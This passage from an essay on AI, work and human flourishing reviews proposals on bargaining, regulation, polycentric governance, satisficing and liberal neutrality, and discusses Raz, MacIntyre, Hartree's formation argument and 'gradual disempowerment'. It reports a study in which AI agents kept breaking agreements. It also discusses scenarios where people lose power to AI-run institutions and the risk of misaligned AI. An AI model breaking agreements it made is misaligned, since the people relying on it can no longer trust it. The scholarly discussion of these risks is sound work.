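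Customers may not have enough power, either. *Teaming Up with AI* warns that if a few companies come to dominate the market, only the largest buyers will be able to set their own terms. Intermediaries also can't yet leave the bargaining to machines. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested AI agents that made agreements with each other in ordinary language. The agents did well when events were predictable but struggled when chance played a large part, and some kept breaking their agreements even when these became easier to keep. Chance plays a large part in human lives, so for now people would need to negotiate the contracts and check that suppliers keep them.

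The proposal therefore looks most promising for results that outsiders can check, such as speaking a language or walking upstairs again after an operation. Taxing harmful business more heavily might be simpler, but officials would have to decide which purchases were good for people, and every company would have a reason to argue with them.

### Regulation at the speed of AI

Edelman and colleagues imagine a company whose AI system gets permits for a huge building project before the people it will displace have time to object. Polls and public meetings would be too slow. One existing proposal is to have an AI system predict what people would approve of from their past preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that such a system would be unaccountable and would treat people's preferences as fixed.

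Institutions could give the public AI delegates that work from a moral graph, which maps the values people judge wiser in each situation. A delegate could negotiate immediately with a company's AI system, and would have to state which of the public's values each demand rested on so that people could check its reasoning afterwards. The graph would need to cover everyone affected. The main example so far is an American trial about a chatbot's answers, which is very limited evidence for using the graph in decisions such as where to build a motorway.

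Edelman and colleagues worry that countries that rely on human decisions will fall behind. This is a real problem when a regulator is too slow to approve something useful. But if a project would drive people from their homes, a government could make the company wait and let the residents speak for themselves. A six-month delay does little harm compared with losing a neighbourhood. AI delegates make more sense for decisions that can't wait, such as stopping an attack on a power grid, where people would mostly agree about what they wanted.

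### Many centres of oversight

Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that any central body could know enough about how different people want to live. They want "polycentric" governance, in which many independent bodies share authority. The term is closely associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals.

On this plan, AI companies would supply powerful models, and other organisations would sell or give away the layer that determines how a model behaves. An educational charity might offer a package for parents who homeschool. An online community could elect a council to decide how strict or friendly its AI should be, much as volunteer moderators now run discussion forums. Members who disliked the result could copy the package, change it and leave. This is already technically possible on a small scale. One method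 connects small models trained on the views of particular communities to a large general one, so that a new community can join without retraining the large model.

Governments would still set broad goals, and would license private regulators to check whether companies met them. Other bodies would settle disputes between AI systems with different values, and standards organisations would make sure the systems could work together. The non-profit Linux Foundation already looks after two standards that AI agents use to communicate.

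Ostrom's examples are encouraging because some of those communities managed their resources well for centuries. But their members usually knew each other and could see who was taking too much water. People who use an AI package can't easily see what it is doing to them, so they would depend heavily on auditors. If companies could choose their own regulator, they would have a reason to choose a lenient one. The government would need enough expertise to notice a lenient regulator and withdraw its licence, but a lack of expertise was one reason for using private regulators.

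Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that few such institutions have operated at scale, but their alternative is still better than a single set of values for everyone. They point to China, where the law requires AI systems to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values". An American company has less power than a government, but its staff are also unelected.

### Enough, and tools that people control

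O'Neill and colleagues think that because companies compete for profit and governments pursue growth, both will tend to use AI to produce more, even when people would be better off with something else. They propose "satisficing" instead, which means making sure that everyone has enough of several things without maximizing any one of them. The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" pictures this as a ring, where people in the hole lack essentials such as health care and education, and beyond the outer edge the economy does too much damage to the planet.

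Governments would enforce the outer limit with caps or taxes on energy and materials, including a limit on how much power data centres may use. Caps matter because greater efficiency can fail to reduce energy use. If AI makes a factory cheaper to run, its owner may produce more and use as much energy as before. Singapore showed that such limits are possible when it stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019, though it did so out of concern about electricity, not to promote human flourishing.

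A more ambitious idea is "collective self-limitation," in which communities discuss and vote on how much is enough, setting limits on their own desires instead of leaving companies to stimulate them. France tried something similar for climate policy in 2019 and 2020, when 150 randomly chosen citizens spent months drawing up proposals. The government adopted only some of them. An assembly might do well at deciding whether to keep AI out of schools until students reach a certain age, but it would have a harder time deciding how big a family's house should be.

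O'Neill and colleagues rely partly on the claim that extra income does little for people once they have met their needs. Evidence from Stevenson and Wolfers, and from Swedish lottery winners, goes against this. The argument that people would lose nothing by having less depends on the claim, but the environmental argument for caps doesn't.

They also want AI to remain a tool. They borrow from the social critic Ivan Illich, who contrasted "convivial" tools, which people control and which make them more independent, with industrial ones that make people dependent. On this view, governments should favour specialised systems that help people solve problems over agents that make decisions for them. Cooperatives or non-profit organisations would own the systems, or countries would develop them together, much as European countries jointly run the physics laboratory CERN.

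Users should have control over AI systems, and a regulator could check for it by asking whether they can see what a system is doing, switch it off without a penalty and manage without it. The distinction between tools and agents doesn't quite capture this control. A blind man may become more independent by having an agent deal with his bank if he can stop it whenever he likes, while a woman can become helplessly dependent on a simple navigation tool that never decides anything for her. The regulator's questions would protect users of both kinds of product.

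## Whether institutions alone are enough

Suppose everyone in a country had a secure income, shared days off, a good school nearby and a real right to refuse an AI system. On John Rawls's liberal view, the country would then owe its citizens little more. Rawls holds that just institutions give people equal liberties, fair opportunities and a fair share of money, and that each person is responsible for forming an idea of the good and living by it, whether that means studying philosophy or watching television.

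Rawls stopped at just institutions because people in a free society disagree about religion, ambition and what makes a life worthwhile, and he thought reasonable people would still disagree after any amount of discussion. When a state spends taxes on promoting one of these views, people who reject that view have to help pay for it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he therefore denied that a state may subsidise universities, opera or the theatre just because they are valuable in themselves.

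Rawls also had reason to expect free people to do more than watch television. His Aristotelian Principle holds that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, will usually prefer chess. If Rawls was right, people in a just society would form many clubs, choirs and congregations without any official choosing which ones should exist.

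Automation would remove one of Rawls's restrictions. In 1988 he wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves, because he assumed that citizens share the burdens of cooperation. If machines did the work, surfers would not be living off other people's labour, and it would be hard to justify giving them less than anyone else.

Rawls's view is easy to overstate because people often conflate three claims about institutions. The first is that institutions are necessary: people can't live well without them. The second is that they are sufficient: people will live well once the institutions are right. The third is that institutions can support things they can't create, such as a friendship or a love of music. Rawls argued that fair means are what a state owes people, which is compatible with many of them living badly. Institutions are sufficient for flourishing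 only if his optimistic psychology is also true.

### What neutrality forbids

Philosophers call the opposing view perfectionism. In politics, perfectionism is the view that the state may promote good ways of living and discourage worthless ones, which is separate from the theory of well-being with the same name. *Perfectionism* (2022), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, notes that modern defenders of the political view generally don't want the state to promote a religion.

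The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes several versions of state neutrality. They have different consequences for a town that wants to repair the roof of its concert hall:

- **Consent:** the town may pay only if everyone under its authority agrees.
- **Consensus:** it may pay if there is broad agreement that music is worth supporting, even if a few residents object.
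- **Neutral reasons:** it may pay for a reason that doesn't depend on a disputed idea of the good, such as bringing trade to the town.
- **Neutral reasons and methods:** even trade isn't a good enough reason if the town pursues it by favouring music over other acceptable pursuits.

The consensus version of neutrality would let a state promote a religion that nearly everyone shared, which does not seem neutral. Many neutralists therefore prefer to restrict the reasons a state can give for its policies.

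They usually defend this by appealing to respect for people as beings who can act on reasons. The philosopher Charles Larmore thinks political principles should be as justifiable to the people who have to live under them as to the people who propose them. Nussbaum adds that people's views of the good are so central to their search for meaning that a government that disparages those views suggests the people themselves are worth less. A perfectionist can reply that people are able to change their minds. A town that explains why it thinks music is worth paying for treats its residents as able to weigh reasons, even if some remain unconvinced. Nussbaum's point also applies mainly to convictions central to someone's identity. A government that declared monastic life a waste would insult monks, but hardly anyone's identity depends on a town refusing to repair its concert hall.

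The philosopher Gerald Gaus objects that all political power is coercive and so needs a moral justification. When a state uses public money to promote the good life, people have to pay for it through taxes whether they like it or not. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* answers that such indirect coercion is justifiable and need not be unfair to any particular group. Governments also tax people to carry out disputed ideas of justice, so those who want the state to stay neutral about the good life have to explain why disagreement matters there but not for justice. A natural answer is that a state can't avoid taking a position on justice but can avoid taking one on the good life.

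That would be harder in a society where most people's income came from the state. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), the computer scientist David Duvenaud suggests that people living on a fixed pot of public money would have to argue that their way of life deserved more of it than their neighbours', and the government would have to decide between them. Equal payments to everyone would avoid much of this, and Duvenaud accepts that the pot could grow. But a concert hall can't be divided equally among people, so the town would still have to decide whether to keep it.

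### Raz on shared options

In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Steven Wall credits the legal philosopher, who taught him, with combining liberalism and perfectionism when most people thought them incompatible. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and can't climb out. He has enough food, and he can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear. Nobody interferes with him, but he isn't running his own life, because all his choices are trivial. Raz concludes that autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options.

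Many of those options exist only as what Raz calls social forms, shared ways of living that other people recognise and support. Anyone can look at birds, but a person can be a birdwatcher only where others treat it as a pastime. Marriage, medicine and orchestral playing also depend on other people in this way. If her town's orchestra has closed, a fair income won't help the eight-year-old girl who might have taken up the cello. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Raz warns that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". He mostly wanted governments to support such practices with subsidies and publicity, without forcing anyone to take part.

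The philosopher Will Kymlicka replied that a state can protect the range of options without ranking them. It could give people tax credits for supporting whichever cultural associations they chose, so that musicians, birdwatchers and darts players could all receive support. This works well for adults who already know what they like, but less well for the girl, who pays no tax and so can't use the credit, and for traditions that take decades to learn and would be very hard to restart after the last teacher died.

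Perfectionists can also be neutral up to a point. One proposal is that the state should support two good ideals evenhandedly if reason can't rank them and both have followers. The town could then treat music and birdwatching equally and still refuse to pay for bullfighting. But officials would have to decide which ideals qualified, and they might recognize the value of opera more readily than that of darts.

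Raz's argument shows that institutions need a different design from the one Rawls's view suggests. They have to sustain a range of shared activities as well as give individuals fair shares. The argument doesn't show that institutions are insufficient, because they could sustain these activities, at least in part.

### MacIntyre on the institutions that practices need

MacIntyre is less confident that institutions will keep a practice healthy. Someone has to raise money, look after the building and settle who is in charge, and the people who do this compete for external goods. A hospital that earns its income from operations gives its surgeons a reason to recommend them, even when a patient would do better to go home and rest.

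*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives American examples of the pattern MacIntyre describes, though it doesn't discuss him. Schools adopted digital technology before there was good evidence that it helped children learn, partly because funding rules encouraged it and the administrative benefits were easy to measure. After the regulator repealed a rule in 1987 that required fair treatment of controversial subjects, broadcasters moved towards partisan programmes because these had become very profitable. The essay links the changes in schools to a rise in the share of adults at the lowest literacy levels, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. That link is weak, because many of those adults left school long ago.

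Some of the essay's evidence suggests that external pressure can help. Thomas Kane, who studies education policy at Harvard, says American pupils' progress began to decline well before the pandemic, after policymakers stopped holding schools accountable for test scores. Removing that pressure may have done harm, though researchers also use test scores to measure the decline. Hartree (2026) points out in *What Will We Do?* that Bach wrote his cantatas with a weekly deadline and a choir that needed music.

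A guaranteed income might make people less dependent on the institutions they belong to. A cellist who doesn't need her salary can leave an orchestra that plays only what sells and start a quartet. But she may still want an audience and a reputation, and she still needs someone to lend her a hall.

Good design can also give practitioners some protection. The Berlin Philharmonic's players elect their chief conductor, which makes it harder for a sponsor to impose one. But the rule is useful only if they vote for the conductor who will make them play best, even if another would make their lives easier. MacIntyre thought practices could resist corruption only if their members were honest, just and brave. Rules can encourage those virtues but can't guarantee them, so his argument supports better design but also implies that institutions alone are not enough.

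### Learning to use freedom

People usually begin to learn these virtues from families, friends and teachers. According to the argument from formation, they also have to learn to use freedom. James Hartree directs the Institute for Classical Dialogue, which teaches teenagers in New Mexico, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He rejects four popular ideas about what people will do when machines do the work, because he thinks each assumes that people lack only free time.

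Hartree disputes some people's prediction that everyone will become an artist. More than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2% centre their lives on it, and Hartree argues that economic barriers don't explain the gap. The prediction that people will turn to reading and reflection also looks doubtful, because the share of Americans who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022, and the median reader finished only two books a year.

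He takes care work more seriously, because ageing societies need so much of it and carers find it meaningful despite low pay. But giving full attention to someone who is frightened or confused is hard, and he expects that people who become carers only because nothing else is left will burn out. Finally, he objects that the games in Danaher's future give people a feeling of mastery without real stakes. A warehouse manager finds meaning in her work because real trucks have to arrive and other people's livelihoods depend on them.

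Hartree argues that people need formation, which means growing up in a community with real standards, where experienced members teach beginners. He thinks they need it early, and cites research in which attitudes already formed by late adolescence explained a third of the variation in how much adults read forty years later. In 2023, only 14% of American 13-year-olds read for fun almost every day, down from 27% in 2012.

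These figures and the history of Marienthal's library support the claim that free time alone isn't enough. But the figures don't show that people lose the chance to learn after childhood. If early attitudes explain a third of the variation, other things explain the rest, and Denmark's folk high schools teach adults. Hartree also gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. He says that the drive to make art is stable and that only some people have it, which would limit how far better schools could spread it, but he also blames schools for failing to cultivate it. He rejects games as an answer, yet includes competitive sports leagues among the institutions that form people well.

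One reader replied that American schools already offer sport, clubs and lessons on emotions, and asked, "What if I don't want to be excellent?" Hartree can answer that even a quiet life among friends takes patience and tact, which people have to learn. Scale is a harder problem for him, and he admitted in a comment that he doesn't know where enough good mentors would come from, since it is much easier to send an income to billions of people than to find each of them a master craftsman.

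Schools are institutions too, so someone who thinks institutions are enough can reply that the argument only calls for better ones. This reply works well for reading and arithmetic and less well for affection and trust, because a law can give parents time off work but can't make them enjoy their child's company. The formation argument therefore shows that institutions are not enough, even if Hartree exaggerates how early it becomes too late.

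### When institutions no longer need people

Even good institutions may not keep serving people well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces workers, officials and artists, governments and companies will have less reason to look after people. People could lose most of their influence without any AI system or would-be dictator setting out to take it.

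Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built better armies and richer economies. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a government might restrict protest just to keep functioning. It would also have less practical reason to let people move around freely, because fewer of them would need to get to work.

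Brink Lindsey's Niskanen Center essay compares people facing advanced AI to horses after cars and tractors arrived. Horses could still pull carts, but the work was worth less than their upkeep, and their numbers fell sharply. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, and the argument is about how much that would protect them.

States funded by oil provide a partial test. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) summarises research on why rulers who rely on taxing their citizens have to bargain with them more than rulers who rely on outside income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might similarly be less attentive to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should enact taxes on AI now, while they still have a reason to share the revenue.

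But governments have reasons to pay attention to people besides needing them. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one, although most Norwegians of working age also have jobs and pay taxes. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people, whose work the economy mostly does without, partly because pensioners vote and younger people expect to become pensioners.

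The Forum essay about American schools questions whether institutions serve people well even now. It cites a study of 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002, in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. If so, being needed as workers didn't give ordinary people much control over policy. This weakens the claim that governments have stayed responsive to everyone because they depend on them, but it also suggests governments respond to economic power, which most people would lose along with their jobs.

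*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies more directly that if AI systems do what their owners want, the profits will still go to human owners, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. Power might then pass to a few owners and officials, but some humans would still have it. The author guesses that all humans losing power is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The author also expects people to understand the problem better as it develops and to have powerful AI to help them respond.

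If most people have no say in decisions, though, it makes little difference to them whether shareholders or machines make those decisions. Even assuming that no small group uses AI to seize power, one could still end up with it because everyone else had lost their bargaining position. Those who had lost it might understand the problem perfectly and still be unable to fix it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising. He points out that a rumour can ruin a sound bank because customers act on what they expect. Similarly, people who expect to lose power may strike, protest or vote for new parties long before they lose it. This makes a quiet decline less likely but doesn't guarantee a good result. Strikes work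 best while employers still need workers, and Duvenaud expects unrest to give governments a reason to restrict freedom.

The dependence argument therefore shows that good institutions may be fragile, but it gives no reason to think they would fail people while they lasted. Their fragility is a reason to set them up early and make them hard to undo. Since any new government could cut a payment to citizens, this might mean giving them shares in AI companies as well, though the shares would be secure only while the state was willing to enforce property rights.

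### Supporting what institutions cannot create

In a society without wages, people would need institutions more than they do now, because they couldn't earn a living. But they would still have to get much of what they want from life from one another. A town can't create friendships or a love of music, though it can affect how many people get the chance to find them.

The state needn't take the leading role in promoting good lives. Wall (2017), in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites the philosopher Joseph Chan's distinction between state-centred and multi-centred perfectionism. In the multi-centred version, clubs, congregations and other voluntary groups take that role, and the state helps when they can't manage alone.

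In the girl's case, the town might pay for the hall and lend her a cello. Her aunt could take her to a concert, and the players could teach her and decide when she was ready to join them. If the town did nothing, perhaps only children from rich families would get to join. If it also tried to do the aunt's job, say by paying people to attend concerts, it would fill the seats with people who wanted the money.

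Hartree thinks governments spoil an activity when they make it the official answer to what people should do with their lives. He predicts that a state that declared care everyone's vocation would get a bureaucratic performance of care. He supports this with brief historical examples, such as the Soviet worker, not systematic evidence. But MacIntyre's example of a child who cheats at chess when candy is the only reason to play suggests how it could happen.

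The town also has to decide how long to keep paying if few children come. Low attendance might mean that children don't want to play, or that they have never met anyone who does. The town would learn most from children who had played for a year or two and then stopped. If nearly all of them were glad they had stopped, the town could reasonably spend the money on something else.
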